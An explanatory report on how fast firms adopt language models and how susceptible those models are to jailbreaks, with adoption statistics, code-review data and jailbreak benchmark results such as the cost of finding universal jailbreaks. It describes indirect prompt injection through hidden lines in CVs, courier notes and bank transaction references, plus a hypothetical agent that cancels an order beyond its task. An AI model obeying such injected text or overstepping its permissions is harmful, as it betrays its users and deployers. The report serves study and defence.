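# Fast adoption of large language models in production and the growing concern about jailbreaks

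## What is a jailbreak, and who depends on a model in production?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which token, a word or part of a word, is likely to come next. A developer first fits the program's billions of internal numbers, its parameters, to a very large body of text, and then trains it further to follow instructions and answer questions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on models of this kind. Because harmful material inevitably gets into the training text, developers also train their models to reject certain requests before release. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls this step safety alignment. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to do what this training and other protections should prevent.

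Most people who depend on a model never try to jailbreak it. They depend on it because a company has put it into production, which in software engineering means that real users rely on the system rather than try it out. A language model in production may be a live service, such as a chat window on a shop's website or an assistant inside a banking app. It may also be a regular step in a firm's own work, as when a recruiter has the model score applications or a clerk has it summarise insurance claims, and the next person in the process works from the result. Anybody with a browser can type into the live service. Only employees use the internal step, but the applications and claims still come from outside, so it is less safe than it looks.

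In either situation, the model may do more than produce text. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, describe how models in office assistants and coding environments can read private data, write files and run code. A model that can act through tools like these is called an agent.

### One assistant and the people around it

Suppose an online furniture shop wants an assistant to answer questions about deliveries and returns. It pays a provider, a company that develops a model and sells access to it, rather than training its own. The shop's software usually sends text to the model and gets text back through an interface called an API. The shop is the deployer because it builds the model into its own product, and its customers type the questions. There are also outsiders who have no contract with any of them, such as a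 courier whose tracking notes the assistant reads or a stranger who receives a fraudulent message that somebody got the assistant to write. The shop, its support staff and its customers are all downstream users because they depend on the model without controlling it.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, publishes a description of intended model behaviour called the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains the "chain of command" at its core. When instructions conflict, OpenAI's outrank those of the developer (here the shop), and the shop's outrank the customer's. Neither the shop nor the customer can override a fairly small set of hard rules, but most of the other rules are defaults that they can change. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec requires the model to follow developers and users except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a restricted,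 safe answer (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, similarly distinguishes between itself, the "operators" who build on its API, and end users.

Within those limits, the shop writes its own instructions, which its software places before every conversation. They tell the assistant to discuss only orders and returns, promise no discounts, and answer in the customer's language. The customer can change the tone and topic as far as the shop allows. The assistant should read the courier's tracking notes for information but not follow any instructions in them.

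Other protections surround the model. The provider may run classifiers, which are separate, usually smaller models that check inputs or outputs and block any they classify as forbidden. A July 2026 Anthropic post lists classifiers alongside access controls, safety training and later monitoring of use. The shop can also add filters, and it sets the tool permissions, which determine whether the assistant may only look up an order or may also issue a refund, and up to what amount. All of these measures, from the safety training to the refund limit, are safeguards.

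This division of labour changes if the shop picks an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published so that anyone can run and alter it outside the developer's control. The shop then loses the provider's classifiers and monitoring, and has only the safeguards trained into the model and any it adds itself. In iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Zico Kolter, chief scientist of the safety company Gray Swan, says that a firm hosting such a model will want to know that it has reasonable alignment built in by default.

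### Why the rules can fail

A refund limit enforced by the shop's ordinary software holds no matter what the customer writes. Safety training, written instructions and classifiers cannot guarantee that a limit will hold, because of how language models work.

A model does not check a request against a list of forbidden ones. Training has made a refusal the likely continuation of text that resembles the harmful requests it was trained on, and the further a new request departs from those, the less certain the refusal becomes. OpenAI concedes that no training process can cover every context that turns up in real use, and that a model may give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. There is also a conflict of aims, which Kumari, in *Explained*, a newspaper guide to the subject, puts plainly: developers train models to be helpful and to follow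 instructions, and then train them to refuse some instructions. An attacker looks for a wording in which the forbidden request passes for an acceptable one. How easily the learned tendency can weaken is visible in experiments that Yi and colleagues review, where further training on only a hundred harmful examples made models much easier to jailbreak. (Those were models of 2024 or earlier, and the method requires the ability to retrain the model, which a customer typing into a chat window does not have.)

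Models usually pick each token with some randomness, so a request that fails once may succeed when repeated or slightly changed. A safeguard of this kind therefore has a failure rate, and the chance that it fails at least once grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in a hundred attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent and a provider that monitors use may close the account long before the hundredth. Even so, a low failure rate may give little protection against someone persistent.

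The courier's notes create a different weakness, because they reach the model in the same stretch of text as the shop's instructions and the customer's question. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares this weakness with SQL injection, which is decades old. In that attack, someone types commands into a web form, and a badly written website passes them to a database, which runs them. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which keeps the command and the visitor's input apart so that the database never treats the input as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can mark some passages as data, or train the model to give the right instructions priority. Both make an attack harder, but the model is again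 relying on a learned distinction. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a helper with privileges that someone without them can misdirect. He advises firms to reduce the risk and limit the damage rather than wait for a cure. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he says, it may be a poor use for a language model.

Classifiers help because an attacker has to get past them as well as the model's own refusals. But they are also trained models, and they err in both directions. Anthropic acknowledges that its classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content and that users can deliberately trick them. To compensate, it sets them to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. Blocking harmless requests is called over-refusal. At the furniture shop, a customer who asks how to dispose of old varnish might get no answer.

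### Jailbreaks, universal jailbreaks and prompt injection

Definitions of "jailbreak" vary. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* defines it as user input *intended* to get round safety constraints, which would include failed attempts. Kumari reports that Microsoft reserves the word for a technique that makes the safeguards fail. In this report, "jailbreak" refers only to those that succeed, and the rest are called attempts.

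People also disagree about which safeguards must fail for an attack to count as a jailbreak. In June 2026 an AI researcher claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5, but an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the researcher's post did not show a jailbreak. The company said the method coaxed the model into continuing despite its refusals, while the separate classifiers that guard against the most serious misuse stayed in place. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the narrower definition, but the distinction is real, since a shop whose assistant insults customers on request has a problem even if no classifier for biological weapons has failed. Under the broader definition, talking a model out of a refusal it should have maintained is already a jailbreak, though possibly a minor one.

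Many jailbreaks work for little more than one request. A universal jailbreak can be reused on most forbidden requests in a whole category, but organisations use different criteria for that breadth. A safeguards document that Anthropic published in May 2025 refers to detailed answers to the majority of questions within a domain. The security nonprofit FAR.AI, in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the draft rating system from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses a scale from zero to three and gives the top score for scope only to a technique that works across at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack. Counts of universal jailbreaks from different organisations are therefore hard to compare.

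The distinction between narrow and universal jailbreaks matters a great deal to providers. In its June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic wrote that every safeguard in use in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and that someone will probably find universal ones in time. Anthropic was contesting a government order, and the argument that nobody can do better helped its case. Still, its account is consistent with what the earlier argument suggests about safeguards that are themselves learned.

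Prompt injection means getting a model to treat an attacker's text as instructions. The attacker can type the text into the conversation (direct injection) or plant it in a document, email or web page that the model will later read (indirect injection). David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. ThreatDown's *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC* quotes another example from the NCSC, in which a bank's assistant answers account holders' questions about their money. An attacker sends a transaction request with the injection hidden in the reference line. The account holder has done nothing unusual, and the attacker doesn't need a login to the assistant.

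Jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap. According to Natanzi and Tang, a jailbreak can be one form or one goal of prompt injection, which can also serve to steal data, misuse tools or extract hidden instructions. If a customer of the furniture shop uses an elaborate role-play to persuade the assistant to write malicious software, that is a jailbreak but not an injection, because no outside text was involved. If a hidden line in the courier's notes makes the assistant refund an order within its normal limit, that is an injection but not a jailbreak, because the assistant routinely issues refunds and no rule against harmful content has failed. If the hidden line instead gets the assistant to write the malicious software, it is both. For the people affected, the practical difference is often that the user is the attacker in an ordinary jailbreak but may well be the victim in an indirect injection.

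None of these terms fits an agent that goes beyond its task when nobody has attacked it. Natanzi and Tang classify this separately as a matter of "agency control", meaning that a model should not exceed its user's intent, its tool privileges or its organisation's policy. Suppose a customer asks the furniture shop's assistant why a parcel is late, and the assistant cancels the order and issues a refund because that closes the complaint. This would be a serious failure, and tighter limits on what the assistant can do would help against both this and jailbreaks. But the failure would not show how easily an attacker could get the assistant past its safeguards, because no attacker would have been involved.

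### The claim and its parts

Researchers have linked jailbreaks to adoption for some years. In a 2024 survey, Yi and colleagues wrote that the "widespread adoption" of language models had raised significant security concerns. They named susceptibility to jailbreaks as a major one and listed possible consequences ranging from privacy breaches to the manipulation of automated systems. Onitiju and Vakilinia (2026) open *Security Assessment and Mitigation Strategies for Large Language Models* with a similar point, citing rapid deployment in production and millions of queries a day, in uses from customer service to support for medical decisions. They argue that one successful attack on a critical system can do damage disproportionate to the number of attackers.

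Neither introduction measures how fast adoption is, but Onitiju and Vakilinia do measure susceptibility. They sent 2,000 hostile prompts to each of five models and found attack success rates between 11.9% and 29.8%. These rates are shares of attempts. Other attack success rates are shares of attacked tasks, where the attacker may try many times at each. Gray Swan's tracker, for example, counts how often an attacker succeeds within 15 attacks. The two kinds of rate are not comparable. The figures are also weak evidence about current models, since GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 2 were already old when the tests ran in the second half of 2025. The researchers had also derived many of their prompts from attack patterns known to work.

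The common claim has three parts: firms are adopting language models fast, the models are susceptible to jailbreaks, and harm grows with use. Evidence for one part does little to support the others, because a survey of companies cannot show that a model is easy to break and a laboratory test cannot show that anyone has been harmed. Kumari similarly points out that a successful jailbreak does not by itself mean that a company has lost data, since the outcome depends on what the model can do and what it can reach. In an example from Anthropic's July 2026 post, a jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell, a grave flaw in widely used software, would have been severe in December 2021, before other tools could find it. The same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

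A crude formula makes the dependence between the three claims clearer:

expected harm = number of attempts × share that succeed × average harm per success

Adoption probably raises the number of jailbreak attempts, because there are more systems to attack and more to gain from attacking them. It may also raise the harm from each successful attack, if firms connect models to customer records and payments. The share of attempts that succeed can fall while the other two rise. If attempts increase fivefold and the success rate drops to a tenth of what it was, half as many attacks succeed, but total harm still goes up if each one does more than twice as much damage as before.

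## How fast are firms adopting language models, and what does that change in their work?

Adoption is the part of the claim with the best official statistics. For the United States, they come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which has included questions on AI since September 2023. Every two weeks, the Bureau sends the questionnaire to part of a sample of 1.2 million businesses. About 20,000 firms answered each round towards the end of 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note that compares three American surveys.

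Until the autumn of 2025, the US Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from about 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau changed the wording to "in any of its business functions", and the share rose to 17% almost at once. *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (Bick et al., St. Louis Fed, 2026) treats this jump as a natural experiment in survey design. The jump reflects the new wording rather than a near doubling of AI use in a few weeks. Firms that used AI for tasks such as drafting advertisements or sorting invoices had correctly answered no to the old question, which covered only production.

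Combining the two series gives a sixfold rise in adoption, from 3.7% to 22% in under three years, but much of that rise comes from a change in the question's wording. Poleg's public chart of the Census data marks a break at November 2025 for that reason. On the old question alone, adoption nearly tripled in about two years. Allen puts growth in the year to September 2025 at 68%, an increase of 3.9 percentage points. On the new question, the share stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). It reached 22% in July, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026).

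Firms have predicted their own AI use fairly well. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), by Kathryn Bonney and colleagues, analyses a longer Census questionnaire from the winter of 2025–26, when 18% of firms used AI in some business function and 22% expected to do so within six months. Allen shows that firms' expectations at the start of 2025 were also about right. If expectations are still a good guide, AI use will not jump soon, because in the survey rounds up to May 2026 only 20% to 23% of firms expected to be using AI six months later.

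AI use has risen since December among firms with at least 20 employees but has not changed significantly among smaller ones, the U.S. Census Bureau found. In the spring, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with less than 20% of those with four or fewer. By industry, the share was about 40% in information, 34% in finance and insurance, and 14% in retail. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* shows a similar pattern in August figures, from roughly a fifth of the smallest firms to more than a third of the largest.

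At the end of 2025 some observers thought growth had stopped. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* used Census data from that November and weighted each firm by its number of employees. By that estimate, the share of Americans using AI at work had fallen by a percentage point, to 11%, and adoption at the largest businesses had fallen sharply. Later readings make a lasting stall unlikely, because growth has resumed and the larger firms account for it. But those readings come from the new question, so they cannot show what happened to AI use in production specifically.

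Europe's official series rises more steeply. Eurostat, the statistical office of the European Union, asks firms with ten or more employees whether they use any of eight kinds of AI technology for any purpose. The share that do was 7.7% in 2021 and 8.1% in 2023, then rose to 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025, according to The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025). The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports that the most common use in 2025 was analysing written language, at 11.8% of firms, and that overall adoption ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. In the information and communication sector, the share exceeds 60%, according to the EU's data portal, data.europa.eu.

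### Why the surveys disagree

Surveys gave both high and low figures for AI adoption in the United States in late 2025. Besides the Census survey, Allen uses the Real-Time Population Survey, which asks individuals about generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), and the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which asks senior executives about their firms.

| Share of... | Figure | Source |
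|---|---|---|
| firms using AI in any business function | 18% | Allen, from the Census survey |
| employment at such firms, in the same survey | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| workers using generative AI for their job | 41% | Allen, from the survey of individuals |
| employment at firms using language models | 54% | Allen, from the survey of executives |
| employment at firms using any AI | 78% | Allen, from the survey of executives |

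Part of the spread arises because some estimates count firms and others count workers. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees. Firms with 250 or more make up only 0.9% of firms but employ 56% of the workforce, and they are the heaviest users of AI. A national bank counts the same as a corner shop in a share of firms, but thousands of times more in a share of employment.

Allen thinks such differences in units and samples are the main reason the estimates diverge, but they cannot be the only one. When Bonney and colleagues weighted the Census answers by employment, the figure rose from 18% to 32%, which accounts for about 14 of the 60 points between the Census result and the executives' 78%. The rest must come from the questions or the people answering them. Census respondents may take the question to mean substantial use, and about one in ten answers "do not know". Executives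 know more about company policy but may feel pressure to report that they are keeping up.

St. Louis Fed economists estimated how American firms would answer the European question. In Europe, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it in production. Applied to the 7% of American firms that used AI in production in early 2025, this ratio gives about 34%. The new Census question then produced 17%, half the estimate. The economists suggest that a list of eight named technologies reminds people of uses that a single general question does not. That may well be right, but it means nobody can yet say whether American or European firms are ahead in adoption.

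There is also a large difference between having used AI and using it regularly. In the survey of individuals, 41% of workers had used generative AI for work, and 12% had done so every day of the previous week. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* contains three different adoption rates from one set of respondents: 88% of small and medium-sized firms had tried AI, 74% used it at least occasionally and 44% used it frequently. Goldman Sachs found an even wider gap in August 2026, when it surveyed 2,473 graduates of its own training programme for small businesses. Some 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). (Owners who sign up for a bank's business course are hardly typical, which helps explain why the 86% is four times the Census figure.)

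"AI" also covers more than language models. Most surveys would count a firm as an AI user if it had a factory camera that spots cracked bottles, but such a camera has no safety rules to jailbreak. In a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, 69% reported some use of AI. The most common use was generating text with language models, at 41%. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese account of the study, reports that the executives themselves used AI for about an hour and a half a week, and that 28% of them never used it.

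These headline figures count a firm as an adopter whether it runs a live public service or has an employee using a chatbot in a browser, and that employee may be acting alone. In MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*, 19% of small-business workers said that staff trying out tools on their own had mostly driven adoption, while 11% credited guidance from the organisation. The reported uses hint at how much of this activity reaches people outside the firm. Small firms most often mention customer service, marketing, bookkeeping and sales to PYMNTS, and 35% of AI-using firms in the EU apply it to marketing and sales. But a firm can use a model for marketing without giving customers access to it, so the number of production deployments remains unknown.

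### From models that answer to agents that act

When a model only answers questions, a person decides what to do with each answer. An agent works in a loop. The firm's software gives the model a goal and a list of tools, and the model writes a request to use one of them. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes its next request, and so on until it reports that the job is finished. A person may approve every step or see only the end result.

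Programmers were among the first to go through this change. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) divide AI coding tools into three generations. Autocomplete tools, such as GitHub Copilot when it launched in June 2022, suggest the next piece of code as the developer types. Synchronous agents write and edit code while the developer works alongside them. Asynchronous agents work on a whole task without supervision and then hand over the result. According to *Agentic Much?* (2026), the first coding assistant with agent-like abilities appeared in 2024, and by the spring of 2025 virtually every major AI company had its own coding agent.

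Many companies have also connected assistants to ticketing systems, chat platforms, code repositories and cloud dashboards, according to Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments*. Some of these assistants can search internal databases, book services or start automated processes with little human involvement. Companies often make these connections through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets a model use many outside tools and data sources. With such connections, the furniture shop's assistant could book the van and pay the refund for a returned sofa, instead of only explaining how to return it.

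McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) has the best-known figures on how many firms use agents. In organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% of respondents said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. McKinsey collected 1,719 responses from 97 countries between 4 May and 8 June 2026, and 36% of them, or roughly 620, came from the large organisations. The respondents were individuals in a panel, not a random sample of firms, and their answers were weighted by national income. McKinsey advises companies on AI, so its respondents may be more interested in the subject than most.

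Even taken at face value, the 40% does not show how much of large companies' work agents do. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* breaks the same survey down by department. Across organisations of all sizes, 12% of respondents were scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management and 10% in software engineering, with manufacturing last at 3%. These shares are low enough that firms scaling agents are probably doing so in only one or two departments.

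Small firms use agents and automation much less. Among owners in the Goldman Sachs survey who used AI, 86% relied on standalone chatbots and 18% used agents, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026). MHL News reports that in a survey by the US Chamber of Commerce Foundation and the polling company Ipsos, 6% of small-business employees who used AI said they automated workflows with minimal human involvement, while 64% mainly used it for drafting, summarising and brainstorming.

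In a Cisco survey, 83% of organisations had planned to deploy agents, while 29% felt truly ready to do so securely. Cisco sells security products and benefits when customers feel unprepared. The survey recorded plans and self-assessments, not actual deployments or tested readiness. Its figures also describe the start of 2025, before most of the coding agents now in use had come out, so they cannot show how prepared firms are in late 2026. More recent evidence also suggests a lack of preparation, though only among small firms. In August 2026, about 74% of the AI-using owners in the Goldman Sachs survey had no formal policy on how their employees may use AI.

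### More code, and less of it read by people

Software companies' tools record every change, which makes it possible to check what people say about AI against what they do. A commit is a small set of changes that a developer saves. A pull request is a developer's request for colleagues to review a completed piece of work and merge it into the main program. A release is a finished version that users can install.

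In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's internal records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

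AI may not have caused all of that, because developers chose when to start using the tools, and those who started early were already far more productive than the rest. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after adoption, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use had not changed in the same months. Their preferred estimate, which removes the effect of anything that affected the whole company in a given month, is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. Most of the gain came with accumulated use rather than at the start. AI does appear to have raised output, but the size of the increase is less certain, because two alternative methods gave a smaller jump at adoption, and in one of them the jump was not statistically significant.

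He and colleagues found that the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, the opposite of what would be expected if people had gamed the public target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the increase. However, the company was close to an ideal case, with no limits on AI spending and many new projects, and the gain in its older code was small and not significant. The result is therefore a better guide to what AI can do under favourable conditions than to what a typical firm should expect.

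Demirer and colleagues studied a much broader group of more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, and followed the work further towards the user. They matched each adopter of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier. Autocomplete raised the number of commits by about 40%. Adding synchronous agents brought the increase to about 140%, and adding asynchronous agents brought it to 180%. But the number of projects each developer worked on rose by only 50%, and releases by 30%.

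The usual comparison of a 180% increase in commits with a 30% increase in releases slightly overstates how much of the extra code fails to lead to releases. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that asynchronous agents cannot release software themselves, so the researchers did not calculate their effect on releases. Without those agents, the increase in commits is 140%. Most of the extra code still does not turn into extra releases.

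Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the human work that remains. They model each stage of production as a combination of what the previous stage delivers and the human effort needed to take it further. How easily one can replace the other depends on a number called the elasticity of substitution, and they estimate it at 0.25, which is low. A simple version of such a model, with equal weight on both inputs, gives

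output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and human effort both start at 1, doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Unlimited code would raise it by at most 26%. The equal weights are illustrative, not estimated in the study, but they show how a very large increase in code can come with only a modest increase in software. The study also found more new apps in three of four large marketplaces, but no increase in total use of new apps. It covers public code better than private code and leaves out software that companies write only for themselves.

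Much of the human work in the middle is review, and at the company with the doubling target, review did not keep pace. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier volume while the number of people reviewing them grew to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while approvals without comment stayed at about half.

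Unreviewed code grew more than the percentages alone suggest, because the total number of pull requests also rose. If the 89% is taken as the rate of human review in early 2025, about 11 of every 100 pull requests had none. By April 2026 there were 310 pull requests for every 100 earlier, and about 99 of them had no human review, nine times as many. Reviewers also left written comments on more pull requests, about 65 by the same arithmetic, up from 39.

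The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in code quality, but they warn that such measures miss many defects and incidents. Security flaws are a good example, because a program can run normally until someone finds the flaw. Reviewing an agent's code also has a second purpose, since the reviewer may be the last person able to notice that someone has manipulated the agent.

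The evidence from public code is less alarming. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI-related repositories from 224 organisations, and counts a pull request as reviewed if a person other than its author formally reviewed it. About 80% of pull requests without traces of AI were reviewed, the same as in early 2024, before agents were in use. The rate for those with traces of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific people produce most of it. Among "fleet operators", whose work carries strong signs of automation, the review rate was already lower than for others in early 2024, at about 50%, and has since fallen below 30%.

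At He's company, too, an AI-written pull request was about as likely to get a human review as another one by the same developer in the same month. Reviewers run out of time when there is too much code, but they do not seem to skip a review because a machine wrote the code. A firm that adopts agents quickly without adding reviewers should expect the same shortage of time.

### Breadth and depth

"Rapid adoption" can mean that many more firms start using AI, or that firms already using it hand over more of their work. Evidence for the first meaning varies by region. In the EU, the number of firms using AI has multiplied quickly since 2023. In the United States, the share of firms using AI has grown steadily, rising four percentage points in eight months, but more than three-quarters of firms still report no recent use. Neither series suggests that most businesses now depend on a language model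 in production.

The second meaning has stronger support, at least among large and technical firms. At He's company, spending on one coding tool rose from $42 per developer a month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, and the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored by the end of that period. A count of adopting firms would miss this growth because the company had already adopted AI at the start. FM magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* reports that 54% of respondents from the largest organisations in the McKinsey survey said they were scaling AI across the enterprise, though most enterprises have yet to see an effect on their earnings.

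The figures support the claim of fast adoption for large firms and for firms that work mostly with information. These firms are quickly giving models more tasks and more systems to work in, and at the one company with detailed records, people check the models' work less as a result. Such firms are a small minority of all businesses, but they employ most of the workforce and often serve very large numbers of customers, so the number of people who depend on a model can grow much faster than the number of firms that use one.

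## How susceptible are current models to jailbreaks?

The more work a firm gives a model, the more it relies on the model's safeguards, and models differ greatly in how well those safeguards hold. In a July 2026 test of four leading models, a reusable jailbreak cost about $58 to find on one model, while the same search found none on two others. Published figures for a single model can differ just as widely because testers count different things. A 5% failure rate and a 63% failure rate may both come from the same test.

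### What the figures count

The model in that example is Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports its results on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. The attack success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, a 4.7% chance would grow to about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured rate for a hundred attempts is well below that, probably because some attacks almost always fail and others succeed quite easily, so it can't be calculated from the rate for one attempt.

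The success rate per attempt also depends on who is attacking. In the spring of 2025, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, invited the public to make AI agents break their rules. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and 62,000 successes (3.4%). That rate includes beginners' first tries and the failed experiments that preceded a success, so it is little help to a firm estimating its risk from a determined attacker. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, by Andy Zou of Gray Swan, reports a rate of 100% from the company's public contests because somebody eventually broke every agent, but that rate doesn't reflect how long the attacker needed.

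Expert hours come closer to measuring the effort an attacker needs. They count how long a skilled tester takes to find a universal jailbreak. But the result depends on what the tester already knows, since a search may take only ten minutes because an old attack from the internet still works. AISI's Xander Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, calls the measure "pretty rough" and adds that his team's attacks have become more sophisticated each time the defences have improved. If so, an hour of the team's time now produces a stronger attack than it did two years ago, and a model that takes as long to break as its predecessor is more robust.

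Monetary cost is easier to compare across models. The tester divides the total cost of the queries by the number of universal jailbreaks found. However, a model with expensive queries will look harder to break than an equally weak one with cheap queries, and the total leaves out the work that went into the attack tools.

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on all of these measures. Scale AI's *Fortress* therefore pairs each of about a thousand hostile prompts with a harmless one on a similar subject, and reports the rate of over-refusal alongside the rate of harmful answers. MLCommons's benchmark grades each system by the same criteria with and without attacks, to distinguish models that give harmful answers when simply asked from those that do so only under attack.

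### From ten minutes to seven hours

The longest official record comes from UK AISI, which has studied more than 30 leading systems since November 2023. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* stated that the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested. The answers obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

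The same report contains the best evidence of progress. AISI's experts attacked two leading models released six months apart, asking both for help with biological misuse. On the earlier model, a publicly known attack worked after 10 minutes. The later one took more than seven hours and required a new attack, about 40 times the effort. AISI credits extra layers of protection at several companies, such as real-time monitoring and faster fixes for newly discovered jailbreaks.

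But two models are too few to show a trend, and AISI chose a category of request that companies defend heavily. Davies reports that a model his team took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse took about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. He also reports that the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours among recent models from different providers. AISI also found that some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

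This unevenness matters to ordinary deployers. The furniture shop worries about insults, fraudulent messages and leaked customer details, which are probably among the less defended categories. It doesn't expect customers to ask its assistant about pathogens. A provider can therefore truthfully report a large improvement in its safeguards that hardly helps the shop.

AISI found little sign that models become harder to jailbreak as they become more intelligent. It compared models' scores on a benchmark of difficult science questions with their resistance to attacks from the 2025 contest and got an R² of 0.097, which means that differences in capability statistically account for about a tenth of the differences in robustness. Many people had expected a stronger relationship, because a more intelligent model should be better at recognizing tricks. Davies notes that more capable models do tend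 to be slightly harder to break, but the effect is much smaller than the fortyfold gain between the two models above. He attributes the large gains to companies' deliberate investment in safeguards. A firm therefore cannot infer good safeguards from a high capability score. The comparison used only one benchmark and models from early 2025, so it leaves open whether the reasoning abilities of newer models help more.

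### Four models under the same attacks

AISI does not name the models in its comparisons, so they are of little help to a firm choosing a provider. The nonprofit FAR.AI publishes a comparison that does name them. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how FAR.AI collected 67 jailbreak methods, most adapted from public sources, and wrote software to combine them. The software assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and one experienced tester chose the combinations for another 500. FAR.AI ran all 1,500 against the flagship models of four companies, through the same interface that a deployer's software would use.

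The harmful requests covered five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats), with 72 requests in each. Outside experts had reviewed half of them. Each attack first had to succeed on at least half of a small sample of requests, and then on at least half of a larger one. Attacks that passed both stages were tested on all 72 requests in the domain and counted as universal if they succeeded on at least three quarters. Automated graders accepted an answer only if it complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained at least half of the harmful details they checked for.

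| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

The expert-guided attacks are more worrying than the prices that news coverage concentrated on. Of the 500 attacks one person put together, 77% were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random attacks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 2%. The tester had not adapted the attacks to either model.

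The dollar figures depend heavily on how they are calculated. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a cost of $24 for cyber requests on Grok 4.5. Timm and colleagues also estimate what an attacker would spend to find one reliable jailbreak, including the cost of confirming that it works and a correction for near-duplicate attacks. That method gives $206 for the same model and domain. An attacker who skipped the cheap first round and tested every candidate in full would spend $954. Almost anyone could afford these sums, and the ranking of the models did not change when the researchers varied their assumptions. But the estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are not market prices.

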